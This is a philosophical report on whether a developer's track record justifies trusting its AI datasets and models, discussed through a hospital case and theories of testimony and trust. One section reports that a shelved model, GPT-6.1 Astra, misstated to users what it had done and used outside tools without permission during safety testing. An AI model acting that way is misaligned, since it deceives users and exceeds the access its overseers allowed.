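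In Goldberg's example, Wilma has known Fred for a long time and knows that he is highly reliable. She believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he is making it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma's thinking is the same in both versions, but she knows where Barney was only in the first. Goldberg argues that her belief in the second version is not even justified, because the process behind it includes whatever in Fred produced his statement, and that part was unreliable.

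Goldberg supports this by comparing testimony to memory. If someone formed a belief by guesswork last year and remembers it perfectly today, the good memory does not make the belief reliable, because its reliability also depends on how it was formed. He argues that the reliability of a hearer's belief likewise depends on the reliability of the statement, which is itself the product of a process that people can assess.

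This is a difficulty for the argument from track record. On Goldberg's view, Fred's spotless record before he lied did not make Wilma's belief justified. Likewise, if the developer's documentation writer made up the sentence about two radiologists, the group is not justified in believing it, even if the developer has never made anything up before. A good record is evidence that the developer's part of the process is in order, but it cannot make up for a failure in that part.

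Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, replies on behalf of reliabilists who count only processes inside the believer's head. They can agree that Wilma lacks knowledge when Fred lies, since she was unlucky in her informant. But they can still hold that her belief is justified, because accepting the word of people like Fred usually leads to true beliefs. Gerken also doubts the comparison with memory, because someone who remembers an old guess did the guessing themselves, whereas nothing in Wilma's own thinking was unreliable.

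The two sides also disagree about a patient whose doctor pretends to test for strep throat, guesses the result, and announces it as certain. Frederick Schmitt, who devised the case, thinks the patient is as justified as one whose doctor ran a proper test. Goldberg suspects that this judgement rests only on the patient's inability to tell the two situations apart. Gerken answers that the judgement can have a better basis, because doctors' statements about medical matters are generally reliable where the patient lives.

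In *Testimonial reliance* (2022), Goldberg again argues that theories concerned only with the hearer cannot represent important features of relying on someone's word. But his view has an odd result. Suppose two developers have equally good records and the group has no reason to prefer either, but only one checked its statement. On Goldberg's view, the group is justified in believing only the developer that checked, even though nothing available to the group could reveal which one that is.

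Gerken's reply seems better for the hospital's purposes. The Entitlement premise is about a user who has good reason to think an artefact is sound, and a group that has been careful about whom to believe still has that reason even if it was told a lie it could not have detected. Goldberg's account is more useful afterwards, when people want to know where the process went wrong.

### Clocks, thermometers and datasets

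None of this applies directly to the model or the dataset, because Goldberg does not count an instrument's workings as part of the process that forms the user's belief. Someone who reads a clock relies on a mechanism that, unlike a speaker, cannot be responsible or irresponsible, rational or irrational.

Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, thinks this distinction does not justify leaving instruments out of the process. Suppose someone who has been indoors all day asks a person who has just come in how hot it is and is told about 35°C, or looks through the window at a thermometer and reads 35°C. An unreliable informant would make the belief worse, and an unreliable thermometer seems to do the same. Michaelian points out that people assess instruments too, though mostly for reliability and not for good sense. He would therefore include instruments in the process, provided that they process information.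 A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree does not process that information. By that test, the hospital's model belongs in the process. The dataset is harder to classify, since the file only stores labels that people or software produced earlier.

Goldberg's own account of instruments gives more attention to the people who make them. On this account, users belong to social practices that entitle them to expect certain things of an instrument's designers and manufacturers. These expectations concern what the makers owe, regardless of what they are likely to do, as when a parent expects a teenager home by ten. If the instrument fails because its makers did not meet these expectations, the unmet expectation can defeat the user's justification, even if the user is unaware of the problem.

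In the stopped clock example from the previous section, a station clock stopped at 9.20 last night, and a traveller glances at it at 9.20 this morning. On the usual analysis, her belief is justified but is not knowledge. Goldberg thinks that if travellers are entitled to expect staff to notice stopped clocks, the staff's failure defeats her justification as well. If nobody has such a duty, the usual analysis stands. This leaves the traveller better off where nobody looks after the clocks, which may seem strange, but she would also have less reason to believe a clock there to begin with.

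A dataset can fail in much the same way as a stopped clock. Suppose the developer's labelling software jammed near the end of the job and labelled the last 5,000 X-rays "normal heart" without examining them. If one patient in ten has an enlarged heart, about 4,500 of those labels are correct anyway. That makes the fault much harder to notice than a stopped clock, which is right only twice a day. The 500 wrong labels are only 0.25 per cent of the whole dataset, and a random check of 300 images would miss all of them about 47 per cent of the time.

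Suppose a member of the group opens one of the 5,000 files, sees "normal heart" and believes it, and the heart is normal. On Goldberg's account, whether the belief is justified depends on what the group could expect from the developer. If developers of medical datasets are supposed to check each batch for runs of identical labels, this developer's failure to do so defeats the justification. If the developer had offered the file as raw output that nobody had checked, it would not have broken that expectation, and the group would have needed its own reasons for believing the label.

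On this view, a track record helps the group predict whether the developer checked the batches, but the developer may owe its users that check whatever its record is. Goldberg also thinks that familiarity with a well-established practice can justify users' belief that its norms are being followed, which is presumably why people rely on kitchen thermometers without knowing who made them. Datasets do not yet have a practice that dependable, as the Kaggle cases show. Where shared norms are weak, users have to rely more on what they know about the particular developer.

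A developer's track record can also help create an expectation. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, notes that on Goldberg's view the relevant norms can come from professional standards, explicit agreements or repeated dealings between people. If the developer has always told users about a fault within a week of finding it, they may now be entitled to expect such a warning. Goldberg also allows users to expect notice of any innovation that affects how they use an instrument, which for a dataset might include a change of labelling software.

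Goldberg regards technologies as products of other people's intellectual work and holds those people responsible for them. Dixon disagrees, and proposes treating some technologies as "artificial epistemic agents" that are accountable for their effects on what people know, but not responsible, because they have no intentions. In practice, this would mean evaluating their outputs against shared standards. That is sensible, but a hospital could do it without calling the model an agent, and would still need to take any complaint to the developer.

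### Duede's argument about deep learning

Goldberg's clocks have an advantage over the hospital's model because people understand them. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what could justify scientists in believing that a deep learning model, a many-layered neural network like the hospital's, is reliable. He considers three familiar kinds of justification and argues that each fails.

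Duede first considers past success. The success of deep learning in general is no reason to trust a particular model, since nobody knows how many attempts failed, and scientists judge a model by its own results anyway. A model that does well on a large test set has an excellent record of its own, but developers can train many models that score equally well in testing and then behave very differently in use. Cases that are rare in a test set can also be much more common in the world. Because nobody can tell what a model has learned by inspecting it, nobody can predict where it will fail. Duede concludes that test results alone are not enough. By the same argument, the radiologist's test of the hospital's model on 20 X-rays is a good guide only if later patients' X-rays resemble those 20.

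Perhaps a model is like a scientific instrument. Some instruments work through a physical process, as in a Geiger counter, where radiation entering a gas-filled tube sets off a cascade of electrons whenever the conditions are right. People can rely on such a process before they understand it, as seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes without a good theory of refraction. A deep learning model runs on a physical computer, but a mathematical function determines its output, and no direct causal link to the patient's heart keeps that function accurate.

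Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed from known principles. Scientists may be unable to check every step, but they know which equations a simulation solves and when the methods for solving them apply. With a trained network, they know the arithmetic but not the principles, if there are any, that it implements. Duede was writing about the interpretability techniques of 2022, which partially explained single outputs but gave no overall account of a model's rules. This step of his argument would weaken if researchers could extract such an account and check it.

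A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still have good reasons to believe the theorem, such as the mathematician's reputation and the fact that other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, because they are reasons to think that someone has good direct reasons. They are worth having only if the direct reasons exist, so the mathematician's reputation cannot replace the proof. He quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with a person who has the evidence. Duede says that even if we grant that a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, so the chain never reaches its end.

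Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he thinks philosophers have not yet properly described what justifies them. The justification will probably involve studying models by observation and experiment, as scientists study nature.

### Does a developer's record fill the gap?

Duede does not discuss developers' records, but one could try adding the hospital's eighteen out of twenty to each part of his argument.

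The developer's track record adds something to the model's own past success. Test scores cannot distinguish a model that will work well in other hospitals from one that will not, but the developer's earlier models have already been used in other hospitals. If eighteen of twenty releases did as well in use as in testing, the developer's tests are probably better than most at catching models that have learned the wrong thing. But the group would want to know how many models the developer trained and never released, since Duede complains that such models are missing from the record of deep learning in general. The track record also doesn't show which patients the new model will get wrong.

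A developer's track record does little to support the comparison between AI models and instruments. Someone who bought a second telescope from a good lens-maker could rely on glass to bend light as it had before. But each newly trained model is a different function, and the developer's earlier successes do not reveal the principles behind it.

The comparison with experts is more promising. Duede looks for reasons inside the model, but the developer's staff may also have reasons. They may have compared the model's verdicts with radiologists' readings at five hospitals and looked into the errors. If so, they hold evidence that the model is right 95 per cent of the time. The developer's good record can then give the group a reason to think that this evidence exists and is good, as the mathematician's reputation does for the physicist with a proof. If the developer never ran the tests, the record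 points to evidence that doesn't exist, just as a reputation would if there were no proof.

A physician can take the developer's word for the model's overall performance, but not for its output on a single X-ray. When the model flags a patient, nobody at the developer has looked at that patient's heart or knows why it was flagged. The developer can vouch for the error rate, and the physician has to work out from that how much weight to give the flag.

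Duede also assumes that people may presume that experts are honest and follow good practice. Academic mathematicians have probably earned that presumption. Whether a company selling a model should get it too is again the question reductionists raise.

### Models that write sentences

The hospital's model produces a flag, which resembles an instrument reading, but many other models produce sentences, which seem more like testimony. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs people get from chatbots fit neither description. Accounts of instruments cover dials and indicator lights, and barely address the content of sentences. Accounts of testimony usually assume a speaker who intends to tell someone something, is responsible for its truth and can be an object of trust, and on the common view only people meet these conditions. Freiman therefore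 proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people form from sentences with a non-human source.

Freiman considers whether a chatbot's output might be the collective testimony of everyone whose writing it was trained on. He rejects the idea because those people did not intend to testify to anything the chatbot produces. He also worries that the idea would hide the role of the engineers and companies who built the chatbot.

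Not everyone accepts that the ordinary notion of testimony is out of place. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that when an AI system reports the date of a battle, people treat the report much as they would a person's, checking it when they can and adjusting their trust to the subject. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies the standards for good testimony directly to AI outputs. These standards include competence and attention to what the audience needs, including some sign of when not to rely on the source. The sign is needed because a source that is right on average can still fail to recognise a case it is not competent to handle.

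Freiman's category is a tidy description, but it probably settles nothing about justification. Suppose the developer updates the hospital's model to display the sentence "The heart is enlarged" instead of a red flag. The physician's belief moves from one category to another, but the evidence for it and the developer's record don't change.

### What a developer states and what it builds

The developer's own documents are a clearer case, because they are testimony on any of the views above. People wrote them for others to believe, and somebody can answer for what is in them. A datasheet describes how the makers of a dataset collected and labelled it and what it is suitable for. A model card does much the same for a model and usually gives test results.

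It may be hard to say whose testimony the statements in a datasheet are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a report by a United Nations population commission whose members had divided up the research. The report could state how population trends differed across the Americas, although no member had known all of this before reading it. A datasheet can be produced in the same way, with one team counting the images, another organising the labelling, and a third writing the text. Some philosophers would say that the developer is the speaker, and others would look for an individual behind the statement. A hospital deciding whether to believe a particular sentence would do well to ask which individual is behind it.

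A dataset's labels are sometimes testimony. If a radiologist looked at an X-ray and typed "enlarged heart" for the dataset, the label is that radiologist's testimony. If software took the label from a radiologist's written report, nobody has asserted it, because the radiologist was writing to another doctor about a patient. The developer does make claims about the labels as a whole, for example that 97 per cent of them are correct. The model's verdicts are not the developer's testimony either, because nobody at the developer has a view on the patient.

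A developer has one record as a speaker and another as a builder, and either can be good without the other. Suppose two developers have each released twenty datasets, of which eighteen were sound. The first described all twenty honestly, and its two failures came from errors that its tests missed. The second claimed in six of its datasheets that two radiologists had read every image, when only one had. Those six datasets still performed as the developer said they would, so they count among its eighteen successes. The two developers therefore have equally good records as builders. But if both now state that their new dataset leaves out X-rays taken at the bedside, the group has much better reason to believe the first.

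A developer's honesty is also a reason to trust it only about what it knows. If an honest developer states that its labels agree with the radiologists' written reports in 97 per cent of cases, the group has good reason to believe the figure. But such labels can still be wrong about the X-rays, as they were in MIMIC-CXR, and a developer that never compared its labels with the X-rays would not know. The group would have to rely on how accurate the developer's earlier labels proved when someone compared them with the X-rays, or have its radiologist check some of the labels against the images.

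## Reliable developers and responsible developers

People who call a developer "reliable and responsible" are making two claims. These are separate because a developer can be honest but wrong about its own labels, or sell a good dataset despite being dishonest. A reliable developer is one whose artefacts mostly turn out sound, and the hospital's evidence of eighteen sound releases out of twenty supports that claim. Whether the hospital should also care about the developer being responsible depends on what trust involves beyond expecting things to work.

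### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, who drew the contrast between betrayal and disappointment in 1986, thought that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on other people's goodwill toward us. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the difference with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women may know this and rely on it, but they do not trust him, so if he starts treating them badly he will disappoint them without betraying them. A developer might likewise correct its faults promptly only because a regulator fines firms that don't. The hospital could rely on the corrections for as long as the fines lasted.

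Karen Jones adds that when someone counts on trustworthy people to do something, they treat that as a reason to do it. Suppose the developer learns that the hospital plans to use a research dataset to help decide which patients see a cardiologist. A merely reliable developer would carry on as usual, but one that is trustworthy in Jones's sense would warn the hospital or run further checks, even if its contract required neither.

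On Katherine Hawley's account, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, whatever their motives. They take care over what they commit to and then do it. If the developer has released a dataset every March but never promised to, the hospital has no grounds for complaint if none comes one year. This account suits companies because outsiders can check whether a company kept its word but can hardly observe its goodwill. Its weakness is that a developer can count as trustworthy by promising very little. One that releases its files "as is", with no claims about them, has no commitments to break but is of little use to a hospital.

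Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups. On rational accounts, trusting people means predicting from their past behaviour that they will do what you need. On affective accounts, such as Baier's and Jones's, it means expecting them to act out of goodwill. On normative accounts, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do, and being able to blame them if they don't. An AI system fits only the rational account, because it feels nothing towards its users and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan argues that rational trust is just reliance, and concludes that people can rely on AI but can trust only the individuals and organisations behind it. Calling the AI trustworthy also helps those organisations avoid blame. Ryan says it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car made its own decision.

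If Ryan is right, the hospital's argument from track record is an argument for reliance, because it is a prediction about the next release based on earlier ones. Trust need not follow the record. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them. Governments sign peace treaties with former enemies whose records are terrible. A hospital might similarly give a developer with a poor record another chance on a small research project, but this would be much harder to defend for a model that decides who gets treatment.

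### Can a model be trustworthy?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that accounts like Baier's build too much human psychology into trustworthiness. On their view, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI system has obligations because it has functions. A human heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to work even though it can't make promises. If it fails to beat at a normal rate, it is malfunctioning.

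An artefact can have a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, have the etiological function of cutting because they have benefited people by cutting things, and that benefit helps to explain why there are still knives. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. They imagine a cancer-detection program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The program works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because recognising such tumours is part of the reason people keep making cancer-detection programs.

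Soundness does not cover this kind of failure, because it depends only on whether an artefact meets its developer's claims. If a developer states that its model flags only the most severely enlarged hearts, the model could be sound and still be poor at detecting enlarged hearts in general. A hospital that counts a developer's sound releases should also look at how much the developer claimed for each one.

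In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) accepts that the account works for cancer detection programs, whose function is to represent something accurately, but doubts that it works for much else. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and it has recommended conspiracy videos in doing so. If every function creates obligations that count towards trustworthiness, the system could be maximally trustworthy, which Carter finds unacceptable. If only functions of accurate representation count, most AI systems cannot be trustworthy, including harmless ones such as AlphaCode, which writes computer code.

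In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply by accepting that all functions count. They say the recommendation system may well be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out the murders the boss orders. In their view, the moral objections are reasons to change the system or use it with caution, but don't make it less trustworthy at its job. This position is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" a much weaker recommendation than most buyers suppose. A hospital told that a developer or model is trustworthy would have to ask what it is trustworthy at, and whether patients need that.

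Kelp and Simion also question whether only people can betray us. They discuss a case of Hawley's in which John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will bring them, but they have no right to the sandwiches, so they cannot feel betrayed when he brings none. The case suggests that betrayal is the failure of an expectation that rests on a norm. If so, an AI system can betray its users, because its functions set norms for how it should work. Kelp and Simion add that people often say they trust their cars.

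The distinction between reliable and responsible developers is the one Goldberg draws between what an instrument's makers will probably do and what they owe its users. It is less convincing when applied to the instrument itself. A model that fails falls short of a norm, but it cannot explain itself, compensate a patient or decide to do better, as its developer can. Even Kelp and Simion's example of the trusted car depends on people, since the reasons given for trusting it include that it is "a trustworthy brand" and well maintained.

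### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Scientists depend on one another's work much as the hospital depends on the developer. John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that modern research needs trust because no member of a large team can vouch for all of its results. He called the trustworthiness of its members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Skill is not enough, since a skilled colleague can also invent data. Colleagues also make choices that have no single correct answer, as developers do. For example, the hospital's developer could set its model to miss 5 of every 100 enlarged hearts and wrongly flag 45 of every 900 normal ones, or to miss 2 and wrongly flag 150. Choosing between these settings means deciding how to weigh a missed diagnosis against a needless referral.

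Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, accepts that science needs trust of this kind and asks what this means for instruments. Strictly speaking, people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it, not the bridge. Likewise, a scientist may use an instrument without understanding it, provided that someone else understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Many AI systems fail the first condition because they are essentially opaque, even to their developers. Koskinen describes a small printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. Its makers had a theory about why it worked, but the reason was not entirely clear.

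One might answer that the scientist and the AI system form a single extended agent, for which the human takes responsibility. Some philosophers who believe in such agents require the human to be able to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that scientists would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but not if it made a less obvious mistake. Similarly, the hospital's physicians would not notice a missed enlarged heart. Koskinen also thinks that computational reliabilism describes scientific practice well but does not address who is responsible.

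A developer's record bears on Koskinen's second and third conditions. If the developer investigated both of its faulty releases, told users what had happened and accepted the consequences, the hospital has evidence that the developer takes responsibility and is somewhat credible. But no number of sound releases gives anyone an understanding of how the new model works, so if Koskinen's first condition is strictly necessary, a developer fails it even with a perfect record.

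But the condition may be too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it reduced pain, yet they could still hold its manufacturers responsible for the purity of the tablets and the honesty of the instructions. The manufacturers knew roughly what the drug did, in what doses and to whom. A developer can know comparable things about an opaque model if it has tested the model on many kinds of patients. A record could then help with a weaker version of the first condition, which requires someone to know where the instrument works and where it doesn't. If the stated limits of the developer's earlier models proved accurate, the hospital has some reason to believe the limits stated for this one.

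Training might still produce a model that misses more enlarged hearts in older women than in younger men, even though nobody at the developer chose that trade-off. Koskinen is right that nobody can take informed responsibility for such a trade-off in advance, but the developer can look for it, publish what it finds and answer for releasing the model anyway. A conduct record shows whether the developer usually does this, which an outcome record of "sound" and "faulty" releases would not.

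### Companies and universities

So far this report has described "the developer" as if it were a person. The goodwill Baier discusses and the honesty Hardwig discusses apply most naturally to individuals, but the hospital is more likely to be dealing with a company or a university department.

Ryan describes two views of trust in an organisation. On the first, the organisation itself has commitments to the people who trust it. On the second, talk of trusting it is shorthand for trusting the many people who work there. The first view has some support from ordinary reactions, since a passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular crew member. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), which builds on Jones's work, also allows that institutions could respond to people's trust, although today's specialised AI systems cannot.

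*The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (Clark, 2024) argues that when an organisation invites others to rely on it, it offers its reliability as a reason for them to act, and so takes on an obligation to be reliable. It is trustworthy if it can recognise such obligations, reason about them properly and act on them. Clark thinks organisations can do this because their members commit to a shared structure for making decisions. On this view, a developer that publishes a datasheet recommending its X-rays for heart research has obligations to the hospital that no single employee has. Clark thinks businesses can be trustworthy, but that it is hard for them because they need a surplus to survive.

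An organisation's qualities can differ from those of its members. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song proposes that people should trust the whole network around an AI system if its technology is reliable and the agents involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well. Conversely, a developer may employ several careless labellers and still publish accurate labels, because its procedures send every disputed image to a third reader.

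A hospital can investigate how a developer handles faults more easily than it can investigate the developer's goodwill. It can ask who receives reports of faults, whether that person has the authority to withdraw a dataset, and what happens when that person leaves. A university does not necessarily handle faults better than a company. If a doctoral student built the dataset and has since graduated, the university may have many honest researchers but nobody responsible for answering the hospital's emails. The hospital could then trust the student and still have good reason not to trust the university to deal with problems in this dataset.

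### Character apart from results

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who holds that speakers must actually be reliable, devised two cases that separate the quality of what people say from the quality of the people who say it. In one, Bertha consistently mistakes one wild animal for another and consistently lies about what she saw. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says it was a deer. Her errors and lies cancel out, so what she says is reliably true. In the other, Stella, a schoolteacher, believes the theory of evolution is false but teaches it accurately because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports. Lackey holds that people can gain knowledge from both women, and concludes that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, not the speaker's beliefs.

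A reliabilist can accept this easily, but it is more awkward for philosophers who hold that knowledge depends on intellectual responsibility, meaning traits such as care, honesty and a willingness to look for one's own mistakes. They can explain Stella's case fairly easily, since she is conscientious about her teaching. Bertha's is harder for them because she is trying to deceive people, yet her statements are as reliable as Stella's.

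If Bertha's perception recovered, she would correctly recognise a deer and then lie about it, so her statements would suddenly become false, and she would warn nobody. Stella's lessons, by contrast, would stay the same if she came to believe in evolution, and she would presumably revise them if scientists revised the theory. A developer could resemble Bertha. Suppose a bug in its software makes it believe that 90 per cent of its labels are correct, when the true figure is 97 per cent, and it dishonestly advertises 97. The advertisement is accurate, but once someone fixes the bug, the developer will probably exaggerate again and advertise a figure above 97.

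A careful developer can also have a worse record than a careless one through ordinary luck. Suppose each has made four releases. Only half of the careless developer's releases are sound in the long run, but all four so far have been. The careful developer's releases are sound 90 per cent of the time in the long run, but two of its four have failed. If releases succeed or fail independently, the careless developer had a one in sixteen chance of four sound releases, and the careful developer had about a one in nineteen chance of at least two failures. Neither record is very unusual, and a hospital that looked only at results would choose the careless developer.

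A reliabilist's conclusion depends on what "reliable" means. If it refers to how often a developer has succeeded in the past, the careless developer is the reliable one. Durán prefers to treat reliability as a propensity, which makes the careful developer reliable and the careless one lucky. A reliabilist can also assess how the hospital chooses. If picking developers by their results usually leads to true beliefs, the hospital may be justified in its choice even when this method misleads it.

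A defender of intellectual responsibility gives the careless developer no credit for its four successes and does not blame the careful one for failures that its checks could not have caught. But a developer that carries on after two failures without finding out why they happened is no longer careful.

A reliabilist who thinks in propensities therefore agrees with the defender of responsibility about these two developers. They disagree when luck plays no part. One developer might care nothing for accuracy but always buy its labels from an excellent supplier. Another might work very conscientiously but use a bad method, such as having two people check every heart label against the written report and never against the X-ray. The first developer's datasets are reliably good and the second's are reliably poor. Some defenders of responsibility think conscientious effort is enough to make a believer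 justified, while others, such as Linda Zagzebski, hold that intellectual virtue also requires reliable success. For a hospital choosing a dataset, the reliabilist is clearly right about this second pair of developers, because conscientious work by a bad method still produces poor labels.

Zagzebski objected to reliabilism that a good cup of espresso tastes no better just because a reliable machine made it, and Goldman's espresso example was a reply to her. Likewise, a sound dataset is no more accurate just because careful people made it. But a responsible developer warns users if its next product turns out to be bad, which even a reliable machine does not do.

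That warning can make a large difference even when two developers are equally reliable. Suppose that one in ten of each developer's models is faulty, and that a faulty model makes 400 errors in every 1,000 X-rays where a sound one makes 50. The hospital reads 1,000 X-rays a month. The first developer finds its faults and tells users within a month, while the second says nothing and its faults come to light after two years. A faulty model from the first developer causes 350 extra errors, and one from the second causes 8,400. Averaged over all of each developer's models, that is 35 extra errors per model for the first and 840 for the second.

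### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence about a developer's conduct can usually be read in more than one way. For example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the launch had been planned for October and that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns about the model.

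Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. Both came up in tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

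On a charitable reading, OpenAI set a standard, tested Astra 6.1 against it and scrapped the model when it failed. This is close to what Askell and colleagues mean by responsible development, which includes a willingness to abandon projects that fail a high bar of safety. OpenAI gave up something of value, since the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided. Zeff says major developers rarely drop a release for safety reasons. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks the decision suggests that OpenAI takes its duty to limit harm seriously, and notes that the company had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

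A sceptic would point out that OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). Zeff adds that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. Releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been embarrassing at best. On this reading, OpenAI resembles Potter's employer, who behaves well while people are watching.

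Both readings are consistent with OpenAI having run the tests and acted on them. They differ over motive, and the decision is fairly weak evidence about that. Suppose a responsible company would have shelved the model nine times out of ten in these circumstances, and a merely prudent one six times out of ten. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then be 60 per cent confident that OpenAI is the responsible kind. A similar decision would be much stronger evidence of responsibility if the company had no other new product, no critics watching and a lot to lose.

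On Hawley's account, OpenAI's motive matters less than whether it had committed itself to a standard and kept to it. A hospital using the company's other models might reasonably take that view, since it benefits from the tests whatever OpenAI's reason for running them. But OpenAI's methods also produced a model that was less honest with its users than the one before. Catching a fault that large is evidence that the tests work, but the hospital still cannot tell how many smaller faults they miss.

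A count of sound and faulty releases would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released it. Some headlines said that the model had lied and cheated. If Ryan is right, the model could not have betrayed anyone, but OpenAI could have, by selling it without mentioning the test results. Jackson's main objection is that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That objection holds even if OpenAI chose well this time, because it could have chosen otherwise.

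## How much a past record can show

The Record premise is that most of the developer's earlier artefacts were sound and that the user has good reason to believe so. A hospital group that cannot judge a new dataset may seem equally unable to judge the previous twenty, since that would take the same skills. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addressed a similar puzzle about how novices can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence.

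### Claims that become checkable

Goldman's solution is that anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who can't follow her calculations can infer that she knows something they don't. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can judge a repair by whether the room gets cooler.

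A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when the question has many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands probably didn't guess. But a dataset can be largely correct without much skill. Like the jammed labelling software described earlier, a developer that labelled every heart normal would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The group should therefore ask what the earlier datasets got right that a crude method would have got wrong.

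The hospital can check some of its labels later, because a patient may have an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the heart directly. But doctors mostly order scans for patients they are already worried about. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 95 of the 100 enlarged hearts and 45 normal ones. If the hospital scans only flagged patients, it will discover the 45 false alarms but none of the five enlarged hearts the model missed. If a much worse model missed 50 enlarged hearts and produced the same 45 false alarms, the hospital would discover none of those 50 either. It might notice that there were fewer flags than expected, but only if it knew how many to expect.

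### Can novices use a record?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use track records to choose experts and can find the right ones that way. But he denies that a novice who is unsure whom to trust can use a record to settle the matter, because reading the record correctly takes expertise. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing your mechanic's advice with what your friends' mechanics tell them would not settle that either, since your friends may drive differently.

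Even experts can disagree about what counts as success. Levy cites research that attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, and other research that finds overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, so if specialists cannot agree on those, a novice has little hope of judging the predictions of rival economists.

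Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who judges questions in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and he sees no reason why people with no expertise should do better. In his view, people actually use records to extend the trust they already have. If the group believes "eighteen out of twenty" because colleagues at other hospitals said so, it has extended its trust in those colleagues to the developer. That works well if the colleagues are good judges, but studying the record more carefully will not help much if they aren't.

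His argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change, where one side may be working to confuse the evidence. He remarks that if a record were clear enough for novices to use, they would already have used it and the dispute would be over. That doesn't apply to the hospital, because the product it is considering is too new for anyone to have argued about. The group also has a radiologist, so it is not a complete novice. But the brake pads are a good comparison, because the other hospitals know that the developer's earlier models ran smoothly and produced believable flags, and they may have counted that as success without finding out whether the flags were right. For each of the eighteen, the group needs to know who judged it sound and what they checked it against.

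### What eighteen out of twenty is worth

Suppose the eighteen successes and two failures are all genuine. A standard way to allow for such a small sample is to start by treating every possible long-run success rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *s* sound releases out of *n*, the chance that the next one is sound is then (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For the hospital's developer:

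(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19 / 22 ≈ 0.86

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A developer with no releases therefore gets 50 per cent, and one with two sound releases out of two gets 75 per cent. The additions matter less as the record grows, so a developer with 180 sound releases out of 200 gets 89.6 per cent, close to the actual rate of 90 per cent.

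The group may know enough to choose a better prior than the uniform one. Suppose it has reason to think that only half of all medical datasets are sound, and gives this as much weight as ten observed releases. It would then add five imaginary successes and five imaginary failures to the record, and its estimate for the next release would be 23 out of 30, or 77 per cent. A group that thought nine in ten medical datasets were sound, and gave that the same weight, would estimate 90 per cent. Two hospitals can therefore agree about the record and still reasonably differ by thirteen percentage points.

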